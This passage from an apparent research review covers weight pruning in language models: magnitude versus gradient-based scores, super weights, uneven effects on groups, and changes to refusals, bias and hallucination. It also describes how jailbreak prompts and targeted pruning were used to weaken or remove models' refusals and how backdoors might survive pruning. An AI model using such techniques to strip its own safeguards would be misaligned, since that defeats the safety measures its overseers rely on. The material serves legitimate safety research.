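Wanda's score is also related to the older methods. If the goal is to preserve one neuron's output and interactions between inputs are ignored, the curvature for each weight is proportional to ‖xⱼ‖₂², so the Optimal Brain Damage score is proportional to the square of Wanda's. SparseGPT includes the interactions and so resembles Optimal Brain Surgeon, but Sun and colleagues report that computing Wanda's scores can be 300 times faster than computing SparseGPT's.

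On LLaMA-7B, Wanda did far less damage than magnitude pruning with the same per-output thresholds. The only difference was that Wanda also used the input norm, so the improvement came from taking account of the inputs. On LLaMA-2-70B, average accuracy on seven tasks was 67.1% before pruning, 67.0% after Wanda and 60.9% after magnitude pruning.

*Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2023) found the same pattern in a separate set of models. Magnitude pruning routinely gave the highest perplexity, so high that the researchers dropped it from the rest of the study. Wanda and SparseGPT kept perplexity close to the original for most models, but Wanda raised Falcon 7B's from 19.93 to 85.68.

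Li and colleagues proved a related result for linear models with plenty of data. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres, for example, multiplies the input by 1,000, so the best weight for that input becomes 1,000 times smaller. The prediction and the increase in loss from removing the weight stay the same, but the square of the weight's magnitude falls by a factor of a million.

When there are fewer examples than weights, the scale of the inputs can change what the model learns. In a simulation with 1,000 inputs and 600 examples, Li and colleagues made the 100 most important inputs five times larger. Larger inputs are easier to learn from, so their weights became more important to the fit even though the weights themselves shrank. Magnitude pruning failed badly when it kept only a few weights, because it discarded these small but important ones. Pruning by hw² did better than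 it had before the rescaling.

### The same function with different weights

Weight magnitudes can also change without changing the network's behaviour. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. So if we multiply all of a neuron's incoming weights and its bias by c, and divide its outgoing weights by c, the network computes exactly the same function.

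For example, a neuron might have incoming weights of 0.4 and −0.2, an outgoing weight of 0.5 and no bias. If its inputs are 2 and 1, the sum is 0.6 and the neuron passes on 0.3. With c = 100, the incoming weights become 40 and −20 and the outgoing weight becomes 0.005. The sum is now 60, but the neuron still passes on 0.3. However, a global magnitude threshold that kept the outgoing weight at 0.5 may remove it at 0.005, and the neuron would then pass on nothing.

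The two versions contain the same information by any definition based on what the network computes, so magnitude alone cannot measure it. The Optimal Brain Damage score is the same in both versions. Li and colleagues show that when a weight w grows by a factor of c, its curvature h falls by a factor of c², so hw² does not change. Wanda's ranking of weights within each output also stays the same. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by c multiplies all their scores by c, and dividing its outgoing weight by c offsets the larger input it now receives.

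Weight decay limits the problem in practice. Among versions of a neuron that compute the same function, the penalty is lowest when the sum of the squared incoming weights equals the sum of the squared outgoing weights. Decay therefore favours balanced versions over extreme ones such as 40, −20 and 0.005.

Li and colleagues tested what happens when the layers start out of balance. They took a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, multiplied the input layer's weights by a constant, and divided the output layer's weights by the same constant. They then trained it to recognize handwritten digits. Training moves each weight only a little in a network this wide, so the final magnitudes mostly reflected the starting ones.

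As the constant increased, the input layer's weights grew but its training contributed less to reducing the loss. This contribution was measured by returning one layer at a time to its starting values and recording how much the loss rose, since zeroing an entire layer would stop the network from producing any output. The small outgoing weights receive large signals from the hidden neurons, so slight adjustments to them have large effects, and gradient descent reduces the loss mainly through them. Doubling the input layer's weights and halving the output layer's multiplies the ratio of the output layer's curvature to the input layer's by 16.

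Magnitude pruning matched curvature-based pruning only when the two layers started with weights of similar size. It removed the entire output layer when the constant was large enough, and the entire input layer when the constant was small enough. Pruning each layer separately avoids this failure. The experiment shows that magnitude pruning depends on choices made before training, including how developers set the initial weights. It used a shallow network and deliberately extreme starting values, so it doesn't show that ordinary networks are this badly balanced.

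### Removing larger weights instead

Saleem and colleagues tested the magnitude rule directly by pruning either the smallest weights or slightly larger ones from ResNet-20. They then measured how sharply the loss rose around each solution, using the 100 largest curvatures. Pruning the slightly larger weights generally led to a much sharper solution, which they interpret as a worse starting point for the next round.

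They also concluded that the smallest weights did not lie in the flattest directions of the loss. This is some evidence against relying too heavily on the weight-decay explanation. In this network, magnitude pruning seems to have worked because w² was small, not because h was also small.

Saleem and colleagues also compared magnitude pruning with random pruning, removing about 89% of the weights at once and then retraining. They measured the loss at points on a straight line between the original solution and each new one. The loss rose slightly on the way to the magnitude-pruned network and enormously on the way to the randomly pruned one. Choosing weights by magnitude was clearly better than choosing them at random, even though it did not identify the flattest directions.

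### Super weights

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found a much more extreme case in LLaMA-7B. Removing a single weight, which they call a super weight, from the model's roughly seven billion makes it produce gibberish. For comparison, they kept that weight and removed 7,000 of the largest others.

| LLaMA-7B | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
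|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Super weight removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2% | 6.08 |

The super weight is unusually large, but some of the 7,000 weights were larger, and removing all 7,000 together lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Size alone would not have distinguished the super weight from thousands of far less important ones.

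The super weight matters so much because of the input it receives. It is in an early layer's matrix that returns the layer's intermediate results to the main stream of the model. Earlier steps in that layer produce an unusually large number, which the super weight multiplies into an enormous activation. Skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output, carry this activation through the rest of the model. The activation keeps the same size and position whatever the prompt.

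Removing the super weight shrank the activation by 75%. When Yu and colleagues restored the activation but not the weight, average accuracy rose from 35.1% to only about 50%, so the activation explains only part of the effect. The pruned model also gave too much probability to very common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

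Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the pruning test on ten models. In five, they removed super weights that Yu and colleagues had located from spikes in the activations. In the other five, they removed the two largest weights they found. The table gives accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions on which guessing scores about 25%.

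| Model | Weights removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 known super weights | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 known super weights | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 known super weights | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 known super weight | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 known super weights | 80.8% | 25.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 largest | 82.3% | 82.2% |
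| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 largest | 74.5% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 largest | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 largest | 76.8% | 76.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 largest | 85.9% | 85.8% |

OLMo-7B's accuracy fell less than the others', but its perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, so it had lost most of its ability to predict text. Removing the largest weights had essentially no effect. The largest weight had a magnitude of 1.20 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.83 in OLMo-1B.

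These results show that the largest weight in a language model isn't necessarily important. Subramanian and colleagues take them as evidence that not every language model has super weights, but the experiment doesn't establish that. They did not search the second group for activation spikes, so those models may have super weights that a search by magnitude missed.

Even an essential weight may be a poor place to store new learning. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only 100 of the super weights they had identified in OLMo-1B and froze everything else, accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 60.7% to 25.3%. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix instead raised it to 64.2%, although they ran this comparison only once. They suggest that super weights act as fixed amplifiers that the rest of the network depends on.

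Whole groups of weights can differ in importance as much as individual weights do. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* studies models that route each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts, and finds that a very small number of experts are crucial to the model.

### General importance and particular behaviours

Even a perfect measure of general importance would not identify the weights behind one behaviour. The loss is an average over many inputs, most of which have nothing to do with that behaviour. Suppose a backdoor trigger appears in one input out of 10,000. If removing one weight raises the loss by 5 on triggered inputs and no others, the average loss rises by only 0.0005. Removing another weight might raise the loss by 0.01 on every input, which makes it 20 times as important by this measure. An engineer compressing the network should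 remove the first weight and keep the second. Someone trying to disable the backdoor should also remove the first, but they could not tell from its low score that it is part of a backdoor.

Magnitude offers even less guidance on which weights to remove because it is calculated without any inputs. A weight of 0.80 may help with grammar, a memorized passage or a backdoor. Pruning the largest weights instead would be no better. Removing the super weight from LLaMA-7B would stop the model from explaining anything, including how to write malware.

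Much of the mathematics still applies to targeted pruning, since a researcher can calculate g and h from the loss on examples of one behaviour instead of the loss on ordinary text. The problem of weights that can replace each other also remains. If A and B both support a backdoor, each may look unimportant when tested alone, and the backdoor may survive until both are removed.

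## What ordinary magnitude pruning removes first

A weight that matters only to rare inputs has little effect on the average loss, so pruning for general importance should tend to damage rare behaviours before common ones. Experiments on image classifiers mostly support this. In language models, pruning damages recall of facts before the ability to use information in the prompt, but its effects on bias and refusals vary by model. Most of the language-model experiments use Wanda or SparseGPT because plain magnitude pruning does so much damage without retraining.

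### Images that pruned classifiers label differently

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 image classifiers without pruning and another 30 at each of several sparsities, removing the smallest weights gradually during training. They called a test image a pruning identified exemplar if the most common label among the pruned networks differed from the most common label among the unpruned ones. This comparison doesn't require the correct label. They also tested whether accuracy on each class had changed by more or less than overall accuracy.

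These are the results for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and about 50,000 test images:

| Sparsity | Average accuracy | Images with a different label | Classes with a significant relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 1,819 | 68 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 2,193 | 170 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 3,073 | 372 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 5,136 | 637 |

Removing half the weights lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, but some classes did better than average after pruning and others did worse. The typical loss was much larger than the typical gain.

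The figures at low sparsity are weaker evidence than they look. With 1,000 classes and a 5% significance threshold, chance alone would flag about 50 classes. Storing the weights at 16-bit precision, which barely changes a network, changed the predicted label of 2,019 images, which is more than pruning 30% of the weights did. Many of these images are probably borderline cases whose label almost any disturbance would change. The counts at 70% and 90% sparsity are too high to explain this way.

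Even the unpruned networks labelled only about 40% of the flagged images correctly. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images without telling them which ones were flagged. About 44% of the flagged images required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. The flagged images were also more likely to show several objects (59% against 40%), and to have a wrong label or too little information to settle on one (20% against 9%). So part of what pruning removed was the ability to reproduce questionable labels.

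Pruned networks were also less accurate on distorted images. At 90% sparsity, their accuracy was 40% lower than that of the unpruned networks on images with one kind of artificial noise, but only 8% lower on images with altered brightness. Hooker and colleagues suggest that a large network uses much of its spare capacity to handle unusual examples, which would explain why average accuracy holds up when that capacity is removed. They did not identify which weights particular images depend on.

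### Uneven effects across groups of people

Rare examples can coincide with particular groups of people. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained networks to decide whether a celebrity in a photograph was blond. Blond women made up 14% of the training pictures and blond men only 0.85%. Removing 95% of the weights by magnitude lowered average accuracy from 94.73% to 93.39%. The rates after pruning in this table follow from the relative increases that they report:

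| Error | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a non-blond person blond | 0.93% | 1.39% | 4.12% | 4.38% |
| Missing a blond person | 62.7% | 67.9% | 19.1% | 26.8% |

The first kind of error rose by half for men and by 6% for women, which Hooker and colleagues attribute to the scarcity of blond men in the training data. But the second kind rose more for women, and the overall error rate rose by about a quarter for both. The difference by age was clearer, with overall error rising 8% for younger men and 49% for older men.

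Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, explain how such differences can arise. They apply the gradient and curvature formula from the previous section to each group separately. Leaving out smaller terms, pruning can raise a group's loss by at most

‖g‖d + λd²/2,

where d is the distance that pruning moves the weights, ‖g‖ is the size of the gradient of that group's loss, and λ is that loss's largest curvature.

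At the end of training the average gradient is close to zero, but each group's average gradient need not be, as long as the groups' contributions cancel out. If a dataset has 900 photographs of one group and 100 of another, the smaller group's average gradient must be nine times as large as the larger group's to cancel it. The smaller group's loss is therefore much more sensitive to any change in the weights. Curvature also tends to be higher for a group whose examples lie close to the boundary between two labels.

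Tran and colleagues tested this on a network that classified faces by ethnicity. As they removed more of the smallest weights, accuracy on the largest group (42% of the photographs) held steady and then rose at high sparsity, while accuracy on the smallest group (7%) fell sharply. However, the formula gives only an upper limit. Moving the weights along a steep gradient can lower the loss as well as raise it, so the formula can identify groups at risk but can't predict which of them will lose accuracy.

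A group's losses may also depend on factors other than its size. According to *Prune Responsibly* (2020), networks with less capacity become worse at recognising objects at different angles, so groups whose pictures vary in angle lose more accuracy.

### Facts fail before learning from the prompt

A language model can answer a question from facts stored in its weights or from information in the prompt. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, designed tasks to separate the two. In some, the model had to answer from memory, while in others the prompt included a passage containing the answer. For the DisentQA questions, the passage contained a made-up answer that contradicted the real one, so memory could not help. They also tested in-context learning, which means learning a task from the prompt, by giving models 32 examples of numbers sorted by an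 unfamiliar rule and asking them to sort another.

They pruned four models with 13 to 33 billion weights using SparseGPT and recorded the highest sparsity at which average accuracy stayed within 5% of its original value. For example, a model that scored 60% before pruning would have to score at least 57% afterward.

| Task | Source of the answer | Highest sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, question only | Memory | 30% |
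| WebQuestions, question only | Memory | 40% |
| TriviaQA with a passage | Passage or memory | 50% |
| NaturalQuestions with a passage | Passage or memory | 60% |
| DisentQA, false passage | Passage | 70% |
| Simple linear rule | Examples in the prompt | 60% |
| Rule from a small neural network | Examples in the prompt | 60% |
| Decision tree | Examples in the prompt | 70% |

Pruning sometimes improved answers based on a passage. OPT-30B's accuracy on the false passages rose by 9.7%, perhaps because its memory of the real answers interfered less with its use of the text. Heavy pruning still had little effect when Jin and colleagues made the linear rule much harder to learn, which suggests that the earlier results on the sorting tasks weren't due only to the tasks being easy.

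Smaller models that were never pruned showed the same pattern. Recall was more than 5% lower in OPT-13B than in OPT-30B, though both were trained on the same amount of text. On questions that came with a passage, even a model with 6.7 billion weights stayed within 5% of OPT-30B. The early loss of facts therefore seems to come from having fewer weights, not from how SparseGPT chooses which ones to remove.

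Jin and colleagues conjecture that each independent fact needs some weights of its own, while one general procedure for learning from examples can serve many tasks. They also found that removing 60% of the weights in LLaMA-13B's feed-forward layers, which process each token on its own, reduced recall by 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights. The two kinds of layer mattered about equally for in-context learning.

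Long reasoning also appears to survive light pruning. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026), models with 10% or 20% of their weights removed by magnitude mostly matched or beat the originals on difficult mathematics and science questions. One of the tests, AIME24, has only 30 problems, so some of the gains may be due to chance.

Compression does not always remove rare facts before common ones. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, tested 11 compression methods, including magnitude pruning, on three models of eight or nine billion weights. Mild compression preserved common and rare facts at similar rates. Stronger compression tended to remove a larger share of the common facts a model had known than of the rare ones, although the compressed models still answered more questions about common facts correctly.

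The two comparisons can give opposite results. If accuracy falls from 50% to 30% on common facts and from 10% to 8% on rare ones, the model keeps 60% of its accuracy on common facts and 80% on rare ones. Some correct answers about rare facts may also be lucky guesses, which pruning would not remove. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the findings on unusual images apply to obscure facts.

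### Invented content

When a model loses a fact, it may answer "I don't know" or give a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues found that compressed models often remained confident in answers that compression had made wrong, so weaker recall doesn't reliably make a model more cautious.

Summaries are different because the source text is in the model's prompt. In *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*, pruned models' summaries had significantly less invented content by automatic measures in 284 of 300 comparisons. Human judges then compared the summaries that Llama-2 7B wrote of 100 news articles before and after SparseGPT removed half its weights. They found more invented content in the original model's summary in 31 cases and in the pruned model's in 14. But the pruned model's summary left out more of the important information in 18 cases, compared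 with 5 for the original. For Mistral 7B, the difference in invented content was only 12 to 10.

Jin and colleagues' results fit the proposed explanation that a model with weaker memory relies more on the text it is summarising. At 50% sparsity, pruned models tended to reuse more of the source's wording. But the explanation is incomplete, because in the Llama-2 models this reuse fell until about 30% sparsity before rising, while the measures of invented content improved throughout.

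When the model answers without a source text, the effect depends heavily on the pruning method. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Perplexity*, removed half the weights from a seven-billion-weight chat model and tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The original model scored 57.7%, compared with 57.5% after SparseGPT, 41.9% after Wanda and 30.5% after magnitude pruning.

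### Toxic text and stereotypes

Pruning can make a model look less toxic by breaking it. Xu and colleagues found that toxicity scores for LLaMA-2-13B fell almost to zero after heavy magnitude pruning, because the output was no longer language and the automatic scorers detected nothing offensive in it. Tests in which a model chooses between given answers avoid this problem. Stereotyping on these tests stayed about the same or increased under the other pruning methods. Even when the average was stable, bias against particular groups rose or fell with no clear pattern.

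In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) asked models 12,148 questions that don't give enough information to answer. The choices are a stereotyped answer, another answer and "unknown", which is always correct. A model that guessed at random would choose the stereotype a third of the time. The table shows how often each model chose it, averaged over five kinds of bias.

| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude, 50% sparsity | Wanda, 50% | Wanda, 70% |
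|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.5% | 6.2% | 6.5% | 33.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 41.1% | 51.9% | 40.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 14.9% | 33.6% | 14.4% | 38.1% |

Mistral-7B after 50% Wanda pruning is the most worrying case. It chose the stereotype far more often than a random guesser would, yet its perplexity had risen only from 4.37 to 4.52, so an engineer who checked only perplexity would have seen almost nothing wrong. By contrast, magnitude pruning raised Gemma's perplexity from 8.94 to 54.05 without increasing its stereotyping.

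Rath and Maliakkal also report that at 70% sparsity, Wanda introduced stereotyped answers on 47% to 59% of the questions where a model had previously given none. They asked each question five times and counted it if even one answer was stereotyped. Chance alone could easily meet this criterion, since five independent random guesses would include at least one stereotype 87% of the time. At that sparsity, the models seem mainly to have lost the ability to recognise that a question has no answer, which Rath and Maliakkal also see as the likely cause.

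### Refusals

Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, found that moderate pruning made some models refuse more harmful requests. They wrote 225 harmful requests, placed each in ten jailbreak prompts, and tested three chat models with seven billion weights each. They used Wanda to prune only the attention layers, an approach that had given the best results in earlier trials.

Pruning increased refusals most in LLaMA-2 Chat, which had the most safety training. Its refusals rose by an average of 8.5% across five categories of harm and peaked at 20% sparsity, with little change on standard benchmarks. At 30% sparsity it refused fewer requests than the unpruned model. Vicuna improved moderately and Mistral hardly at all. Hasan and colleagues counted irrelevant or incorrect attempts to answer as successful jailbreaks, so a model could not score better just by becoming less capable.

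Their other tests add little support. Out of 5,720 prompts based on a standard set of harmful requests, LLaMA-2 Chat refused 5,699 before pruning and 5,706 at 20% sparsity. Against an automated attack, the unpruned model failed on four of ten requests, the 30% pruned model on none and the 40% pruned model on four. Ten requests are too few to establish a trend, and the best sparsity in this test differed from the best in the main experiment.

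Hasan and colleagues propose that pruning acts as a regularizer, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. The pruned model assigned a lower probability to the artificial wording of jailbreaks than the original did. It also concentrated its attention more narrowly. When processing the words of a harmful request, it attended more to the request's other words and less to the surrounding story. This shift peaked at 20% sparsity, as refusals did, but the match doesn't show that one caused the other.

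*Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) addresses the concern that compression may remove structures needed for refusals. Its method detects adversarial prompts and protects those structures when it prunes. At 30% pruning, it produced higher refusal rates than an ordinary version of the method in all three models tested, by up to 50% for the same amount of computation. The comparison shows that the choice of what to remove affects refusals. It does not contradict the improvement at 20% pruning, because it involves larger structures, more pruning and different prompts.

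The conflict is still partly unresolved. Most plausibly, light pruning can help a well-trained model resist some jailbreaks, while heavier pruning damages its refusals. A rise in refusals could also mean the model has become more reluctant to answer anything. *UniComp* (2026) accounts for this by combining tests of jailbreak resistance and refusal of misuse with a test of whether the model wrongly refuses harmless requests.

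### Why these effects are hard to aim

An engineer who uses general pruning to change a behaviour can mainly adjust the sparsity, which also affects everything else. Raising it might reduce invented content in summaries but cause more omissions. Refusals might improve up to 20% sparsity and weaken at 30%. The best setting for one model may be useless for another, as Mistral's results show. The engineer would therefore have to test every behaviour of interest after each change.

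General importance scores don't single out the weights behind a particular behaviour either. Wanda and SparseGPT estimate importance from ordinary text, which may include few or no harmful requests, so a weight needed mainly for refusals could score as low as one needed mainly for harmful answers. Which of the two is pruned first depends on their sizes and on how active their inputs are in ordinary text.

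Changing what the pruning score is designed to preserve can change the side effects. *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) adds a measure of bias to SparseGPT's objective. On one test of toxic text and another of harmful requests, models from three families gave fewer unsafe responses when pruned this way than when pruned with ordinary SparseGPT. This improvement in safety was also a side effect, since the added measure concerned bias.

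## Choosing the weights that serve one behaviour

To target a single behaviour with pruning, researchers need a measurement that depends on it. They can measure how far fine-tuning moved each weight, estimate how much each weight contributes to particular outputs, or train the mask that determines which weights are removed. A weight's magnitude enters each calculation differently.

### The changes that fine-tuning leaves

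A behaviour learned in fine-tuning depends on changes to the model's weights. Researchers call the full list of these changes a task vector. If a weight went from 0.500 to 0.512, its entry in the task vector is 0.012. Adding the task vector to the pretrained weights gives the fine-tuned model.

Subtracting a task vector can also weaken a behaviour. *Dissecting Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2024) describes how another team did this with the language model GPT-2 Large. The team fine-tuned the model on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original weights. The toxic share of the comments the model wrote fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and its perplexity rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. This method shifts weights throughout the network, whereas pruning sets a chosen few to zero.

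Trimming a task vector comes closer to choosing the weights that serve one behaviour. It works like magnitude pruning, but ranks the changes fine-tuning made to the weights instead of the weights themselves. The largest changes by absolute value are kept and the rest are set to zero, which returns those weights to their pretrained values. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (Horoi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers often trim task vectors so that they can merge several fine-tuned models into one. The merging method TIES drops the smallest changes, while DARE drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

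In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025) tested how much a model needs of its task vector, the set of weight changes made by fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy rose from 81.9% to 89.0%, but the model's average score on four general tests fell from 62.0% to 14.0%. Setting the smallest 90% of the changes to zero barely affected RTE accuracy. General ability stayed poor until they zeroed more than 90%, and by then RTE accuracy was falling. The largest 10% of the changes therefore carried most of the gain on RTE and much of the damage to general ability.

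Huang and colleagues suspected that a change does more damage when it is large compared with the original weight. They scored each change by

S = |Δw| − m × |Δw|/|w₀|,

where Δw is the change, w₀ is the pretrained weight and m is the average magnitude of the pretrained weights in the same matrix. Suppose m is 0.02 and two weights each changed by 0.001. If one weight started at 0.04, its change scores 0.0005. If the other started at 0.01, its change scores −0.001, so the method would discard it first. Keeping the highest-scoring changes gave 89.7% on RTE and 62.4% on the general tests. The size of a change was a useful guide to the new skill, but Huang and colleagues also needed the magnitude of the original weight to separate the skill from the damage.

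Some learned material may be hard to find this way. Horoi and colleagues found that in the last part of a long fine-tuning run, a model mostly memorizes a few difficult examples, and that merged models tend to get those examples wrong. The changes behind a memorized passage may therefore be more fragile than those behind a broad skill, although the experiments tested merging, not removal.

### Keeping the largest changes and undoing them

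*How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) directly compares large and small weight changes. The experiment used ALFWorld, a text simulation in which a model has to find and move household objects. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, raised the success rate of a seven-billion-weight Qwen model from 17.7% to 78.3%. The researchers then kept only some of the weight changes and returned every other weight to its value before training. The table gives the success rates.

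| Share of changes kept | Largest | Random | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 75.0% | 27.6% | 23.7% |
| 10% | 78.1% | 37.9% | 21.4% |
| 30% | 80.1% | 65.5% | 23.6% |
| 50% | 80.0% | 76.7% | 24.0% |

The largest 2% of the changes restored about 95% of the improvement, while the smallest half restored about 10%. But exact sizes seem to matter much less than this suggests, because the model still succeeded 79.8% of the time when Xu and colleagues kept the sign of every change and made them all the same size.

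Part of the contrast may come from weights that did not change at all. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning altered only 5% to 30% of a model's parameters. If that was also true here, the smallest half of the changes were mostly zeros and could not have restored anything. A random sample would also have contained many zeros. If a fifth of the weights changed, the largest 2% contained as many real changes as a random 10% and did far better, at 75.0% against 37.9%. But if only a twentieth changed, the fair comparison would be with a random 40%, which would probably have scored around 70%, leaving the largest changes with only a small advantage.

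Keeping only the largest changes shows that they are nearly enough to restore the skill, but not that the model needs them, since the other changes might have restored it too. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, a 2026 paper, makes this distinction for CLIP, a network that matches images with text. It uses "retention" for keeping only the selected changes and "reversion" for undoing them while leaving the others in place. A drop in performance after reversion is evidence that the skill depended on those changes. In one test, keeping only the changes to the value and output matrices of the attention layers recovered 81% of the improvement from fine-tuning. However, these experiments selected changes by their place in the network, not by size.

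One column of the ALFWorld table is effectively a reversion test, because keeping only the smallest half of the changes means undoing the largest half. This reduced success to 24.0%. The test is still very blunt, since someone trying to remove one behaviour would want to undo far fewer changes. Undoing a random half left the success rate at 76.7%, so many of the changes could apparently make up for the loss of others. Undoing only the largest 2% might therefore achieve little, but Xu and colleagues did not try it.

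Even when a behaviour depends on a change to a weight, zeroing the weight may be the wrong way to remove that change. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.500 to 0.512, restoring the old value removes only the added 0.012, while pruning removes the full 0.512, including whatever the weight did before fine-tuning. Restoration is more precise, but it requires a copy of the earlier weights and can't remove anything the model had already learned by then.

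*Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) describes a method for restoring weights after fine-tuning has damaged a model's safety training. The method calculates the gradient g, for each weight, of a loss that compares the fine-tuned model with the original, safer one. If fine-tuning changed a weight by Δw, resetting it should change the loss by about −gΔw. The method therefore considers only weights for which g × Δw is positive, and resets those with the largest gradients rather than those that changed most. If the model then gets worse at its new task, the method can return some of the reset weights, 20% by default, to their fine-tuned values.

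### Estimating a weight's effect on one behaviour

The same calculation works when the weight goes to zero instead of back to an earlier value, and it needs no earlier copy of the model. Suppose a jailbroken model has answered a request for malware. Let the loss be the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to this answer, so a low loss means that the model is likely to produce it. Zeroing a weight w changes the loss by about −gw + hw²/2, as before, where g is now the slope of this particular loss and h is its curvature. Leaving out the curvature gives −gw. Orgad and colleagues therefore score each weight by

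I = w × g.

The score comes from SNIP, a 2019 pruning method. Researchers often use its absolute value, which estimates how much the loss would change but not in which direction. Orgad and colleagues keep the sign. A negative score means that zeroing the weight should raise the loss, making the harmful answer less likely, so the weight supports the behaviour. For example, a score of −0.12 predicts that the loss would rise by 0.12, making that answer about 11% less probable. A positive score means that the weight suppresses the behaviour. When Orgad and colleagues pruned the weights with the most positive scores, the model became more harmful, and they used this to disable its refusals for testing.

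Pruning moves a weight to zero, so the weight's magnitude is the distance it moves, and the gradient gives the effect per unit of distance. Multiplying the two estimates the effect of pruning the weight. The product also avoids the rescaling problem that affects magnitude alone. Rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights without changing what the network computes changes their gradients by the inverse factors, so the product for each weight stays the same.

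### From scores to a pruned model

A weight that supports harmful answers may support harmless ones as well. Orgad and colleagues' procedure, B-TAP (short for Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning), therefore scores every weight twice:

1. Collect prompts and responses that show the target behaviour. For harmful answers, Orgad and colleagues took 412 requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and had a jailbroken copy of the model answer them.
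2. Calculate each weight's signed score on these responses and average it over the examples. Select the fraction q of weights with the most negative averages.
3. Score the weights again on preservation data, this time ignoring the sign. Orgad and colleagues used 412 ordinary instructions and responses from a dataset called Alpaca, without the safety-related ones. Select the fraction p with the highest scores.
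4. Take the weights selected in step 2 and drop any that also appear in step 3.
5. Set the remaining weights to zero.

Here is the calculation for three weights.

| Weight | Value | Target gradient | Target score | Preservation gradient | Preservation score without sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.40 | −0.12 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| C | 0.01 | −0.20 | −0.002 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

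Magnitude pruning would remove C, the smallest weight, with almost no effect on the target behaviour. C's target gradient is four times as steep as A's, but its target score is 50 times smaller because zeroing C changes the weight by only 0.01. Suppose B-TAP selects the two weights with the strongest target scores, B and A, and protects the one with the highest preservation score, A. It then prunes only B, which is predicted to raise the target loss by 0.12 and change the preservation loss by just 0.003.

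Weight A also shows why B-TAP ignores the sign on preservation data. Its signed preservation score of +0.60 estimates that removing A would reduce the loss on ordinary text by 0.60. This estimate uses only the slope, which is unreliable for a change as large as removing A. If the curvature h were 0.5, the missing term, hw²/2, would be 1.0, and removing A would raise the loss by 0.40. A high score of either sign shows that ordinary behaviour is sensitive to the weight. Orgad and colleagues add that the sign is more easily distorted by noise, and they found that signed scores for the target and unsigned scores for preservation gave the best trade-off.

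The fractions p and q still require trial and error. Orgad and colleagues pruned the model with many combinations and measured its harmfulness on 100 requests set aside for this purpose, along with its accuracy on trivia questions. They chose the combination with the highest accuracy that kept the average harmfulness score below 0.1. If no combination did, they chose the one with the lowest harmfulness score among those that lost no more than a tenth of the accuracy. This search partly makes up for the rough weight scores because it measures the effects of pruning directly. The final sets contained about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion.

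Because magnitude is a factor in the score, B-TAP might work just by removing weights of a certain size. Orgad and colleagues tested this by pruning random weights. They took the same number from each matrix, with nearly the same spread of magnitudes, and excluded every weight that B-TAP had chosen. Pruning these weights did not reproduce the fall in harmful answers, and neither did pruning the weights that came next in B-TAP's ranking. The effect therefore depended on which weights they removed, not just on how many, how large or in which layers.

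### Scoring whole neurons

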